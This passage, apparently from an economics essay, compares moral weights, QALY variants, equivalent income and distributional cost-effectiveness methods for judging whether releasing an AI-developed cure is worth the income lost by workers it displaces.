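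Coefficient Giving still seems to value a healthy year of life at $100,000. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets out the funder's standard that each dollar it spends should do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000, or should buy healthy life at $100 a year. These are equivalent only if a healthy year is worth $100,000. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) puts the funder's weight on health, relative to income, 25% above GiveWell's. That is also consistent with the $100,000 rate, which is 2 log units of income for someone who earns $50,000. A doubling of income is 0.69 log units, so GiveWell's 2.3 doublings are about 1.6.

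These choices affect where a lot of money goes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced new funding that brings Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years.

### The release at these rates

In the reference case, the income losses are about 200,000 log units in the spread version and 223,000 in the concentrated version. At Coefficient Giving's rate, the health gain is worth 30,000 × 2 = 60,000 log units, so the release's losses are more than three times its gain in both versions.

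The release breaks even if a healthy year is worth 200,000 ÷ 30,000 = 6.7 log units in the spread version, or 223,000 ÷ 30,000 = 7.4 in the concentrated one. Dividing the dollar figures from cost-benefit analysis by an income of $60,000 puts them on the same scale and shows why that method gave a different verdict.

| Source of the rate | Log units per healthy year | Value of 30,000 healthy years |
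|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 1.6 | 48,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | 2 | 60,000 |
| Official US value of a life, spread over 40 years | 5.9 | 177,500 |
| *Break-even, spread version* | *6.7* | *200,000* |
| *Break-even, concentrated version* | *7.4* | *223,000* |
| Official US value of a life, applied whole to each patient | 15.8 | 473,000 |

The release's health gain outweighs its economic loss only at the full official value, which doesn't account for how few years the patients have left. GiveWell's weights for whole lives bring the gain closer to the loss than its weight for a healthy year does. If each of the 2,000 patients counted as much as a five-year-old child, the gain would equal 268,000 doublings of one person's income for a year. The loss would still be larger, at about 289,000 doublings if it is spread out and 322,000 if it is concentrated.

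The charities' rates come from places where people are far poorer than the workers in the reference case. Open Philanthropy thought richer people might value health more highly relative to income, and it planned to test rates from 2 to 6 log units for decisions in rich countries. Even 6 is not enough here, but the spread version would pass at that rate if the cure gave each patient 17 years instead of 15.

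The charities also choose among gifts, so a family that doesn't get a cash transfer is no poorer than before, whereas a displaced worker loses income. If people mind losing a fifth of their income more than they would enjoy getting it back, log units understate the loss, and the release looks even worse.

### One rate, two prices

The same log rate gives very different dollar values at different incomes. At 2 log units, a healthy year is worth 2 × $60,000 = $120,000 to someone on $60,000 a year and $2,000 to someone on $1,000. In dollars, the method seems to value the richer person's health 60 times as highly as the poorer person's.

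As long as the analyst keeps the sum in log units, the method values a healthy year at 2 for rich and poor alike. The dollar prices differ because a dollar matters 60 times as much to someone on $1,000 as to someone on $60,000. Suppose a government could tax a household on $60,000 by $3,000 and use the money to give one more healthy year to someone on $1,000. The household would lose about 0.05 log units and the other person would gain 2, so the government should do it, even though $3,000 is more than the poorer person's $2,000 price for a healthy year. That price is only the most that should come out of the poorer person's own income.

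It is a mistake to compare the local price of health in one country directly with dollar losses in another. An AI company that valued a cure at $2,000 a year in a poor country and a lost American salary at its full dollar amount would count the poor person's health at a sixtieth of its value. Comparing lost income across countries in dollars is also misleading. A loss of $2 for each of 100 million people on $1,000 a year totals only $200 million, but it is about as bad, in log units, as the $12 billion loss in the spread version. If AI takes over call-center work in poor countries, the dollar total will understate the harm.

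### Asking people in poverty

GiveWell wanted rates that reflected the views of the people its money reaches. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes the resulting survey, for which the research organization interviewed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019. Interviewers asked the kind of questions economists use to estimate the value of a statistical life. They also asked people to take their community's point of view and choose between a program that saves lives and one that gives cash to some number of families. They raised the number of families until the person switched to the cash program, which showed how many transfers that person considered as good as saving a life.

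Respondents valued preventing deaths more highly than earlier estimates had suggested, and valued young children's lives more than older people's. Open Philanthropy interpreted their answers to mean that they valued a year of life at between 2.1 and 3.8 log units of income.

According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, about 38% of respondents chose to save children's lives over every amount of cash offered, up to $10 million. Their answers give no exchange rate that an analyst can include in an average, so the final weight depends heavily on how the analyst treats them. GiveWell thought that taking these answers at face value would inflate the weight on saving lives. Some respondents may have found small probabilities hard to follow, and others may have worried about seeming callous.

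In January 2025 GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to look for better ways to measure beneficiaries' preferences. The team began with interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March, then ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, in Uttar Pradesh, India. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* lists the techniques they tried. Interviewers asked people to explain the questions back to them and to say how certain they were of their answers. They warned people that hypothetical choices often differ from real ones, and gave them time to think. They also asked what other people would choose, and tested a scoring system designed to reward honest answers.

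None of this made the answers more consistent. The Kenyan results were similar to those of 2019, and roughly a quarter of respondents said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of cash transfers. Many also refused to trade off cash against less anemia in children, and nearly everyone refused to trade away a young woman's access to family planning. When interviewers asked why, many people gave moral reasons unrelated to quantities, such as a duty to save life.

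The refusals are hard to dismiss as noise, because they recurred six years later under better questions and people could explain them. If the refusals are sincere, these respondents would approve the release in the reference case however much income other people lost. They would probably also approve it if the cure saved only one patient, which few defenders of saving lives would accept at a cost of $12 billion. The survey did not include a case like that, and its questions were about giving cash, not taking away somebody's pay.

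### Whether log units fit the very poor

Both charities assume that a given percentage rise in income benefits everyone equally. Ligon and Woolley (2022), in *GiveWell’s Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor*, argue that this assumption is wrong for the people who receive GiveWell's cash.

As families grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their budgets on food, a pattern economists have observed since the nineteenth century. This would not happen if wellbeing depended only on the logarithm of total spending, adjusted by a single price index. Households at every income would then divide their budgets in the same proportions, and a family that became twice as rich would buy twice as much of everything. Because poor families spend a larger share of their budgets on food, a rise in food prices hurts them more than a single price index would show.

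Ligon and Woolley used data on some 40 kinds of spending from an experiment in Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly gave cash to randomly chosen households. They estimated how much an extra shilling was worth to each household from how spending shifted between goods. The transfers raised total spending by about 18%, but by their measure households were about 47% better off. They concluded that cash to the very poor does 2.6 times as much good as GiveWell had calculated. If so, a health program that doesn't raise incomes and had looked ten times as good as cash would be only 3.8 times as good.

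The evidence that log utility fails to describe these households is strong, but the figure of 2.6 is less certain. Purchases show which goods people cut back on when money is short, but many different scales of need would produce the same purchases, and Ligon and Woolley chose the simplest. Their estimates come close to the log rule for the better-off households in the sample, so the objection to log utility gives no reason to change the calculation for a worker whose income falls from $60,000 to $48,000, though it could matter a great deal for one whose income falls from $1,000 to $800.

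### A QALY that includes consumption

Academic economists have tried to build a unit of wellbeing that covers both goods from the start. In Cookson, Skarda and colleagues (2021), in *Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption*, the unit is a year of good life, and an analyst needs to choose three numbers to calculate it. Minimal consumption is the level at which even a year in full health is worth nothing to the person living it. Standard consumption is the level at which a year in full health counts as exactly 1. The third number is η, as in the welfare weights. A simple formula with these parameters is

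wellbeing in a year = health weight + value of consumption − 1

where, if η is 1,

value of consumption = ln(consumption ÷ minimal) ÷ ln(standard ÷ minimal)

Suppose the analyst sets minimal consumption at $1,000 and standard consumption at $60,000. A woman lives on $30,000 with an illness whose weight is 0.8. Her consumption is worth ln(30) ÷ ln(60) = 0.83, and her year is worth 0.8 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.63. A cure would raise that to 0.83. Doubling her income without a cure would raise it to 0.80, so on these assumptions she should slightly prefer the cure.

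For other values of η, the value of consumption is

(minimal^(1−η) − consumption^(1−η)) ÷ (minimal^(1−η) − standard^(1−η))

If the patients in the reference case also live on $60,000, their gain is still 30,000 of these wider QALYs. The workers' and households' losses depend on η:

| η | Concentrated loss | Spread loss | Release, with a gain of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,500 | 48,900 | Fails in both versions |
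| 1.3 | 28,700 | 24,900 | Passes in both versions |
| 2 | 4,200 | 3,400 | Passes in both versions |

A higher η makes the workers' losses count for less here, whereas in the cost-benefit sums it made them count for more. Those sums fixed the value of a dollar to someone on $60,000, while this method fixes the difference in welfare between minimal and standard consumption at 1. With a higher η, more of that difference comes from the first few thousand dollars and less from the income between $48,000 and $60,000. Someone who thinks money matters a great deal to the poor and little to the comfortable should therefore be readier to accept losses for comfortable workers in exchange for years of life.

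The conclusion depends on whether η is 1 or 1.3, and both are common values. Economists who estimate η from life satisfaction or spending would struggle to rule out either. A developer that published a single total from this method, without the table, would hide the assumption it depends on.

### Equivalent income

The QALY with consumption uses one formula for everyone. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and various co-authors have developed a measure that lets each person's own preferences set the rate. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with full health, she would think exactly as good as her actual income and actual health:

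equivalent income = actual income − the most she would pay for full health

Suppose a violinist and an accountant each earn $60,000 a year and have the same partial hearing loss. The violinist would give up $30,000 a year to hear normally, so her equivalent income is $30,000. The accountant would give up only $6,000, so his equivalent income is $54,000. The same hearing loss has left the violinist much worse off than the accountant, but a standard QALY would not show this difference. Fleurbaey and his colleagues have asked people about such trade-offs in a pilot survey.

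Analysts compare people at full health because, if two healthy people differ only in income, it is clear who is better off without knowing how much either cares about health. They then convert each person's illness into a loss of income, and can give priority to whoever ends up with the lowest income.

To apply the measure to early death, the analyst needs a common length of life as well. Suppose that length is 80 years, that everybody's preferences follow the log rule, and that a year on $1,000 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Somebody who lives on a steady income has an equivalent income that solves

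years lived × ln(income ÷ $1,000) = 80 × ln(equivalent income ÷ $1,000)

Suppose the patients would die at 50 without the cure and at 65 with it, and everyone else lives to 80.

| | Equivalent income if the developer withholds | Equivalent income after release |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | $12,900 | $27,800 |
| Displaced worker | $60,000 | $58,350 |
| Household in the spread version | $60,000 | $59,998.50 |

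The patients start far below everyone else and stay there even with the cure. If the analyst adds up the logarithms of these incomes, the release still fails, because the patients gain about 1,500, against losses of 2,800 for the workers or 2,500 for the households. An analyst who cares more about the worst off can use a steeper rule, such as scoring each person at minus 1 divided by equivalent income in thousands of dollars. A proportional gain then counts for more the lower the person starts. Under this rule the patients gain 83 points in total, against losses of 47 for the workers or 42 for the households, so the release passes in both versions.

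The release passes because the patients would otherwise die young. If the cure extended lives from 75 to 90, the patients would gain only 23 points by the same rule and the release would fail. The two cases are equal in QALYs, since both give 2,000 people 15 more years in full health.

### Lives and incomes during COVID-19

Governments faced this kind of choice in 2020, when restrictions on work and travel slowed the spread of COVID-19 but cost people their incomes. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, Fleurbaey and several colleagues compared policies of suppressing the virus, controlling it so that hospitals could cope, and letting it spread. They argued that the usual tools were poor guides because the value of a statistical life either gives more weight to richer people or, as a single average, treats a death at 85 like a death at 25. Counting QALYs, they argued, leaves out lost income.

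One proposal is to estimate how each policy would affect the whole lives of people in different age and income groups, combining income and years of life into one measure of wellbeing for each person. The analyst can then add up everyone's wellbeing or give extra weight to people whose lives go worst overall. In the pandemic, the extra weight lowers the priority of most people who died of COVID-19, because they were old and had already had long lives. It raises the priority of many people who lost work, because they were young and badly paid.

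In 2021, Maddalena Ferranna, one of Adler's co-authors, found with J.P. Sevilla and David Bloom that greater concern for inequality can favor either strict or loose disease control, depending on whether the disease or the restrictions fall more heavily on people who are already badly off. They also found that such concern strengthens the case for redistributing income alongside the restrictions. Similarly, a developer that gives priority to the worst off can't infer from that principle alone whether to release. It also needs to know how old and how poor the patients are and who would lose their jobs, and company announcements about cures and automation rarely cover either.

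### Where the rates come from

These methods avoid putting a dollar price on a life, but the analyst must still make other choices, including whose preferences to use. GiveWell has mixed the views of staff, donors and poor people in two African countries, and Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* gives equal weight to other funders' judgments, the views of people in extreme poverty, and a calculation based on happiness. There are reasons to consult each group, since staff have thought about the question longest, donors supply the money, and recipients live with the result. These reasons would not justify an AI developer using its own employees' values, because the patients and workers it affects are mostly neither its donors nor its beneficiaries by choice. The developer could ask them, but patients and workers would probably give different answers.

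Equivalent income uses each person's own preferences, which seems to avoid the problem. But it can count illness as doing little harm to people who have never been healthy, or who have never had money to spend on health, because they may say they would pay little for it. Hammitt (2026), another economist who worked on the pandemic comparison, argues that there is no objective way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's, so analysts have to choose their weights and should not pretend to have measured them.

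Methods of setting the rate also differ in whether they value a rich person's year of life more than a poor person's. A constant rate of 2 log units per year of life values them equally. But if income makes life better, and a better life is more worth extending, then the rich person's extra year does more good. On the log rule, a year with 100 times the income would be worth 4.6 log units more. Open Philanthropy accepted that this follows from assumptions it found plausible, called the reasoning deeply concerning, and noted that it makes little practical difference to a funder because saving lives costs so much less in poor countries. An AI developer can't always rely on that difference in cost. If it is choosing whether to work first on a disease of rich countries or of poor ones, the research may cost the same for both, and a method that gives richer patients' years more weight will favour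 the disease of rich countries.

The income at which life becomes worth living is the hardest number to defend. It was $1,000 a year in both academic examples, but the GiveWell survey reached families who live on about $300 and whose answers show that they value their lives. On the log rule, a lower figure makes every year of life worth more. At $100 a year instead of $1,000, a healthy year on $60,000 rises from 4.1 log units to 6.4, close to the rate at which the spread version breaks even. The spread version would break even at $76, and the concentrated version at $35. In the other direction, Coefficient Giving's rate of 2 would mean that somebody used to $60,000 should find life not worth living below about $8,100 a year, which is more than most people in the world's poorest countries ever earn.

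## Counting everything as health, and weighting who gets it

An analyst can avoid setting an exchange rate between income and healthy years by measuring both the economic losses and the health gains in healthy years. The cure adds healthy years, and lost income takes some away, because people with less money may eat worse, put off seeing a doctor or become depressed. The analyst then asks whether the release creates more health than it destroys, and who ends up with it.

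Health economists including Miqdad Asaria, Richard Cookson, Susan Griffin, Ole Norheim and Anthony Culyer developed distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which extends ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis by reporting who gains and who loses health, and can weight the results accordingly. They reject the view that analysts should add up the total and leave fairness to the tax system. Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns* that ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis already contains a judgment about fairness, because it counts a QALY the same whoever gets it.

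### Who gains health and who loses it

The standard example is bowel cancer screening in England. Since 2006 the National Health Service (NHS) has offered people in their sixties and early seventies a test for blood in the stool every two years. At first only 54% of those invited took part, ranging from 61% in the least deprived areas to 35% in the most deprived. *Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis of health care programmes* (Asaria, Griffin and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of raising participation. A basic reminder letter sent to everyone costs £3.50 per person and raises participation by 6 percentage points. A more personal reminder, sent only to the half of the population living in deprived or ethnically diverse areas, costs £7 per person and raises it by 12 points. The two options cost about the same in total and bring in about the same number of people.

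Asaria and colleagues started with lifetime health before any screening. They divided the population by sex, neighborhood deprivation and ethnic diversity, and estimated how many QALYs a newborn in each group could expect. The least healthy fifth could expect 62.7 and the healthiest fifth 73.7.

They then estimated that healthier groups gain most from bowel cancer screening, partly because people in these groups are more likely to take the test. Survivors in these groups also have more healthy years left than survivors in less healthy ones.

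The next step is to find out who pays. Money for reminders comes out of other NHS care, and Asaria and colleagues assumed that every £20,000 moved in this way costs patients elsewhere one QALY. Nobody knew which patients those were, so they spread the loss equally across all groups. Subtracting it from the gains gives the new distribution of lifetime health:

| Option | Net gain over no screening, per million people | Gap between healthiest and least healthy fifths |
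|---|---|---|
| No screening | – | 10.986 QALYs |
| Standard screening | 40,372 QALYs | 11.031 QALYs |
| Screening with targeted reminder | 41,581 QALYs | 11.027 QALYs |
| Screening with reminder to everyone | 42,642 QALYs | 11.033 QALYs |

All forms of screening improve health in every group but also widen the gap between groups. Sending a reminder to everyone produces 1,061 more QALYs than sending a targeted one, but leaves the gap about two days of healthy life wider. Choosing between them means deciding whether a slightly more equal distribution of health is worth giving up about a thousand QALYs.

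The option that produces the most health often also reduces inequality, so nobody has to choose between the two. Vaccination programs in poor countries tend to do both. Cookson, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age*, cite a review of 54 studies, of which 78% found that the program studied made health fairer and 6% found that it made health less fair. They suspect that researchers study fairness mainly where they expect favorable results, and that many overlook the people who bear the cost.

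### The Atkinson formula

To compare an option that produces more health with one that shares it more equally, an analyst can reduce each distribution to a single number. The usual choice comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who proposed it for incomes in 1970. It is the equally distributed equivalent, the level of health that, if everybody had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution:

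equally distributed equivalent = [average of health^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for inequality aversion, or how much total health one would give up to share it more equally. If ε is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As ε rises, the result moves toward the health of whoever has least. (If ε is exactly 1, the formula needs the average of the logarithms instead.) The value of ε also implies an equity weight, a factor that makes a QALY count for more when it goes to someone with worse health:

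equity weight = (health of better-off person ÷ health of worse-off person)^ε

Suppose half of a population can expect 62 healthy years and the other half 74, so that the average is 68.

| ε | Equally distributed equivalent | Weight on a QALY for the worse-off half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 67.7 | 1.2 |
| 5.36 | 66.6 | 2.6 |
| 10.95 | 65.4 | 6.9 |

Somebody with an ε of 10.95 would accept a cut of 2.6 years in average health if everyone then had the same amount.

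In the screening example, the reminder to everyone is better if ε is below about 8, and the targeted reminder is better above that. The ranking can also depend on who bears the health lost elsewhere. At an ε of 7, the reminder to everyone is best if all groups share the loss, the targeted reminder is best if the healthiest group bears it all, and standard screening with no reminder is best if the least healthy group does. The ranking can also depend on which differences in health analysts consider unfair. If they treat differences between rich and poor neighborhoods as acceptable, the reminder to everyone is best at every level of ε that Asaria and colleagues tested.

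### How averse people are to inequality

Most estimates of ε come from surveys. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (2016), Robson, Asaria and colleagues asked 244 people to choose between two government programs. Program A always added seven years in full health for the richest fifth of the population and three for the poorest fifth. Program B always added three years for the richest fifth, but its gain for the poorest fell from eight years to two over seven questions. Someone who cares only about total health would switch to program A once B gave the poorest fewer than seven years. The median respondent stayed with B until the poorest gained only about 3.5, giving up more than a third of the total gain for equality, which implies the ε of 10.95.

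Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) put the same choices to Americans in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, and the median respondent switched at the same point. The resulting ε is lower, at 9.1, only because the researchers assumed a wider initial gap in health. The American answers were much more polarized. The researchers could not classify the answers of more than half of the 965 people surveyed. Among the rest, about a third favored the rich, 41% would have given up some of the poor's health gains to narrow the gap, and only 1.4% wanted the largest total.

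Careless answers may account for some of the extremes. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, tested whether respondents could read a graph, understood the task and took enough time over it. Of those who did badly, 20% chose program B every time, compared with 5% of those who did best. After the researchers removed the less reliable answers, the median ε was 5.36. Describing the two groups as rich and poor instead of giving them neutral labels did not change the median, which suggests that the typical Dutch respondent cared more about people having little health than about their having little money.

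Asking people to divide resources gives even lower estimates. In *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023), 337 people in the UK used sliders to divide resources among three imaginary individuals, some of whom gained more health per unit than others. The repeated choices let the researchers separate each person's preferences from mistakes. Nobody just maximized total health, but the median ε was 3.2, and a single estimate for the whole group was 1.4. At the high end, the Dutch team lists an Australian survey with a median of 27.

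The weight also depends on how health is measured. According to *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, an ε of 10 gives the most deprived group in England a weight of 4.8 with one common measure and 21.7 with another. A developer that took ε from one study and estimates of lifetime health from another could easily get a weight that no respondent had endorsed.

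Cookson (2024), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, treats values of ε from 0 to 11 as plausible. Even the high values usually leave a health service's decision unchanged, though in some cases they might justify paying up to 30% more per QALY. His example is an invented medicine, loosely modeled on a real one, for sickle cell disease, which in England mostly affects people in deprived areas. The medicine costs £40,000 per QALY, above the limit of £30,000. With an ε of 10, the cost per weighted QALY falls to about £28,000, and the medicine would meet the limit at any ε above 8. Paying 30% more per QALY would not be enough to justify the release in the reference case, which costs several times what a health service would pay.

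### Turning lost income into lost health

The release takes no money from a health budget, so an analyst has to find the health losses among people who lose income. Cookson and colleagues warn that the usual reasoning about lost health is harder to apply when households bear the cost.

In the concentrated version, the cure's 30,000 QALYs equal 0.3 QALY for each of the 100,000 displaced workers. If the average worker loses more than that, the release reduces total health. A worker loses 0.3 QALY if depression lowers the weight of her health from 1 to 0.9 for three years. The average loss is also 0.3 if one worker in a hundred dies 30 years early and the others stay well. Studies have found higher death rates among displaced workers, so a loss of this size is possible.

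If the loss is spread across 100 million households, nobody loses a job, but each household has slightly less to spend on things that keep it healthy. The economists James Broughel and W. Kip Viscusi have estimated that a loss of roughly $100 million in income causes one extra death. That figure would follow if people cut ten cents of life-protecting spending for each dollar they lose, and $10 million of such spending prevents one death.

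At that rate, the $12 billion loss causes about 120 deaths, while the cure prevents 2,000. Even if each of the 120 people lost 40 healthy years, the total would be 4,800 QALYs lost against 30,000 gained. The release would cause as many deaths as it prevented only if every $6 million of lost income caused a death. Measured in total health, the spread version therefore clearly favors release, although the exchange rates that charities use gave the opposite answer. Those rates count everything that $120 can buy, while this calculation counts only its effect on survival.

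Applying the same rate to the concentrated version would also give 120 deaths, or about 0.05 QALY per worker, which is far less than 0.3. The concentrated version reduces total health only if losing a job does much more harm than we would expect from the effect of a small income loss for everyone.

### Weighting the release

Suppose each displaced worker loses one QALY, going from 70 lifetime QALYs to 69, and the cure raises each patient's total from 50 to 65. The release then lowers total health, because workers lose 100,000 QALYs and patients gain 30,000. But the gains go to the people with the least lifetime health, so a sufficiently high ε would favor the release.

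With ε equal to 2, for instance, each person's lifetime health contributes −1 ÷ health to the total. Each patient's contribution rises by 1/50 − 1/65 = 0.0046, and each worker's falls by 1/69 − 1/70 = 0.0002. Across 2,000 patients and 100,000 workers, the gain is 9.2 and the loss is 20.7, so the release still fails. People whose health does not change contribute the same amount either way, so the analyst can leave them out.

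| ε | Where the value comes from | Most each worker could lose before the release fails | Verdict if each worker loses 1 QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis | 0.30 QALY | Fails |
| 1.4 | UK slider experiment, whole group | 0.40 | Fails |
| 3.2 | UK slider experiment, median | 0.58 | Fails |
| 5.36 | Dutch survey | 0.92 | Fails |
| 9.1 | US survey | 2.0 | Passes |
| 10.95 | English survey | 2.9 | Passes |

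The release passes if ε is above about 5.8. The Dutch survey is too coarse to show whether the public's ε is above that threshold. Its estimate was 5.36, and the next value it could have produced was 7.43. If the median response had been half a question further along, the release would pass.

The survey questions also involved groups whose average health differed by 12 or 14 years. Here the patients are 20 years behind the workers, and the weight grows quickly with the gap. At an ε of 10.95, a healthy year for a patient with 50 QALYs counts about 40 times as much as one for a worker with 70. Nobody in the English survey was asked about a trade like that, and many who accepted a weight of seven might reject one of 40.

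An analyst who compares social groups may also reach the opposite conclusion from one who compares individuals. The patients are worse off as individuals because they would die young, but most distributional analyses compare the average health of richer and poorer groups. Suppose the patients come from the richest fifth of the population, which averages 74 QALYs, and the workers from the poorest fifth, which averages 62. The Dutch ε then makes a worker's QALY count 2.6 times as much as a patient's, and the release fails if each worker loses more than about 0.12 QALY, or six weeks of healthy life. Cookson notes that people use "health inequality" for both comparisons. He also notes that a new treatment's effect on inequality usually depends most on who has the disease, because differences in uptake are smaller than for screening or vaccines. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about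 the fairness of a cure from the incomes of the people who have the disease.

High inequality aversion doesn't always favor the cure either. If all 120 people who die in the spread version were aged 30, they would be the worst off in the comparison, with only 30 healthy years each. The spread version would then pass at an ε of up to about 5.9 and fail above it, even though it saves far more people than it kills. Deaths from slightly lower incomes would more likely be among older and sicker people, which would weaken this objection to the release.

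*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2026) suggests a way to favor the worse off without choosing ε. A planner could pick a position in the distribution, such as a tenth of the way up from the bottom, and choose the policy that gives the person there the highest welfare. A lower position means more aversion to inequality. Among the 102,000 people whom the concentrated version affects, the patients make up the bottom 2%. At any position within that 2%, health rises from 50 to 65, so the planner approves the release. At any higher position, health falls from 70 to 69, so the planner refuses. The planner no longer has to compare the size of one person's gain with another's loss, but the verdict depends only on whether the chosen position is above or below 2%, not on how much people gain or lose.

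### Severe illness or social disadvantage

NICE already uses one kind of equity weight, counting a QALY as 1.2 or 1.7 when a disease is especially severe. It measures severity by how much less health patients can expect under current treatment than other people of the same age and sex. The weight is 1.7 if patients lose at least 18 QALYs or at least 95% of the health they would otherwise expect, and 1.2 for smaller losses of at least 12 QALYs or 85%.

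The patients in the reference case would lose all their remaining health without the cure, so their QALYs would get the higher weight. Their 30,000 QALYs would count as 51,000, and each displaced worker could lose 0.51 QALY instead of 0.3 before the workers' losses outweighed the patients' gains.

Severity weights depend only on the health a patient is about to lose, whereas the Atkinson weights used here depend on lifetime health, so the two can conflict. Suppose each worker loses 0.4 QALY, or 40,000 in all, which exceeds the gain, so the release fails without weights. With the severity weight, it passes whether the patients would otherwise die at 50 or at 75. With the Atkinson formula, it passes at any ε above about 1.4 if the patients would die at 50. If they would die at 75, it fails at every ε from 0 up, because these patients have already had more healthy years than the workers can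 expect.

Giving priority to the most severely ill can conflict with reducing lifetime inequality. Cookson compares a drug for late-stage skin cancer with a program that screens mothers for depression. Concern for severity favors the drug, because its patients are close to death. Concern for lifetime inequality favors the screening, because most people who die of skin cancer are over 70 and have had more health and wealth than average, while the babies of depressed mothers can expect less of both. He argues that severity generally favors hospital care for older people with advanced disease, and inequality favors early care for children and people of working age. A developer choosing between research on advanced cancers and research on the early causes of illness in poor areas faces the same conflict.

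In May 2025, NICE updated its manual so that companies can submit distributional cost-effectiveness analyses. Under NICE's *Support document*, companies should normally compare neighborhoods by level of deprivation, assume that every group takes up the treatment equally, and assume that the health lost elsewhere falls on all groups equally. They should not apply inequality aversion weights to QALYs. A committee can therefore see how much a medicine would narrow the health gap between rich and poor areas, but has no formula for deciding what that is worth. Some respondents to the consultation questioned the decision to leave out the weights.

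NICE has a formula for weighting health gains to dying patients but none for gains to poor patients. Without a set weight, committees can give inequality as much or as little importance as they like, so the difference doesn't settle which group NICE cares more about. The University of York, where researchers developed the method, expected the update to make "a modest but real difference" to funding decisions (University of York's *CHE's health inequality methods used in NICE technology evaluation* (2025)). A July 2026 paper for NICE's board reports that staff are tracking how often companies submit this evidence and what committees do with it (NICE (2026)).

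Cookson and colleagues also oppose using the weights as a universal formula. They want analysts to show what follows from different degrees of concern for equality and let decision makers choose. This advice suits a public committee that has to explain its decisions, but a company that followed it would have conflicting conclusions and nobody with public authority to choose among them.

### Income and work as goods in themselves

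The main objection to counting everything as health is that people want money and work for reasons other than health. Suppose two displaced workers each lose $12,000 a year for ten years. One becomes depressed. The other stays well but gives up her plans to buy a house and help her children through college. An analyst who counts only health would record a loss for the first worker but not the second. If every worker coped as well as the second, this analyst would find no loss in the concentrated version and would approve the release even if it helped only one patient.

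Health services leave income out because Parliament gives them money to improve health, and because counting earnings would make them favor patients with good jobs. But an AI developer may directly lower people's incomes, and it can't dismiss that effect as somebody else's responsibility.

Applying a health-based ε to lost income is also a problem because people may not be equally averse to inequality in health and in income. *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health* (Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei) found that the average person surveyed was more averse to inequality in income than in health. Nearly half of those surveyed showed very little aversion to inequality in health.

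One solution is to report money alongside health without combining them. Researchers who study health programs in poorer countries often do this, since medical bills can push families into poverty. Cookson and colleagues describe a study of a tax that would raise cigarette prices in China by 50%. Over 50 years, the poorest fifth of the population would gain 79 million years of life and the richest fifth 11 million. The researchers valued the benefit of avoiding ruinous medical costs at $2 billion in total, about 70% of which would go to the poorest fifth. Both results favor the tax. For the release, however, separate results would show a health gain and an income loss, and the developer would still have to weigh one against the other.

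Hansen, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2026), in *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation*, propose combining them. They describe each person by a health weight, a number of years of life, and a level of productivity from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most a person could contribute. Productivity can include unpaid work at home and in the community. One of their formulas multiplies the three:

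score = health weight × productivity × years^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and makes extra years count for more in a short life than in a long one. Another formula uses a weighted average, in which σ (sigma) is the share of the weight that goes to health:

score = σ × health weight × years^γ + (1 − σ) × productivity × years^γ

The weighted average is easy to apply roughly to the concentrated version. Suppose pay is a fair measure of productivity, the workers' health doesn't change, and γ is 1 for simplicity. If their pay drops 20% for ten years, each worker loses two productive years, 200,000 in total. The patients gain 30,000 healthy years and, if they all return to full-time work, 30,000 productive years. The release then passes only if productivity gets less than 15% of the weight. If the patients have retired and contribute nothing measurable, the limit is 13%.

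The multiplied formula gives the retired patients much less weight. Their productivity is 0, so their score is 0 however long they live, and saving all 2,000 of them has no value. If the analyst measures productivity by pay, a year of life for someone earning $120,000 counts twice as much as a year for an equally healthy person earning $60,000. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could favor people who are of working age or highly productive over those who are retired, disabled or poor. They suggest using an exponent to limit the effect of productivity differences. They also warn against counting the same loss twice, which could happen if the health weights already reflect the effect of illness on earnings.

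The formulas also allow only mild aversion to inequality in length of life. Because γ lies between 0 and 1, the equivalent value of ε is below 1. Hansen and colleagues note that fewer than 19% of participants in the UK slider experiment had an ε in that range. A developer that adopted the formulas to account for work would have to set aside most participants' views on fairness in health.

Productivity is also an odd way to describe what a displaced worker loses. When illness keeps a bookkeeper at home, her work may not get done, so output is lost as well as health. When an AI system takes over her job, the work still gets done, perhaps faster and more cheaply. Society may produce more than before, but she has lost her salary and a job she may have been proud of.

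## Measuring lives by wellbeing

An analyst could account for both the bookkeeper's lost salary and her lost pride by asking how satisfied she is with her life. Her answer would reflect her income, health, work and whatever else matters to her, so the analyst would not have to decide in advance how much each should count. The economists Richard Layard, Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel have developed this approach, as has the Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit research group. In their view, a cure and a layoff both matter because they affect how well people's lives go for them.

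### A unit of life satisfaction

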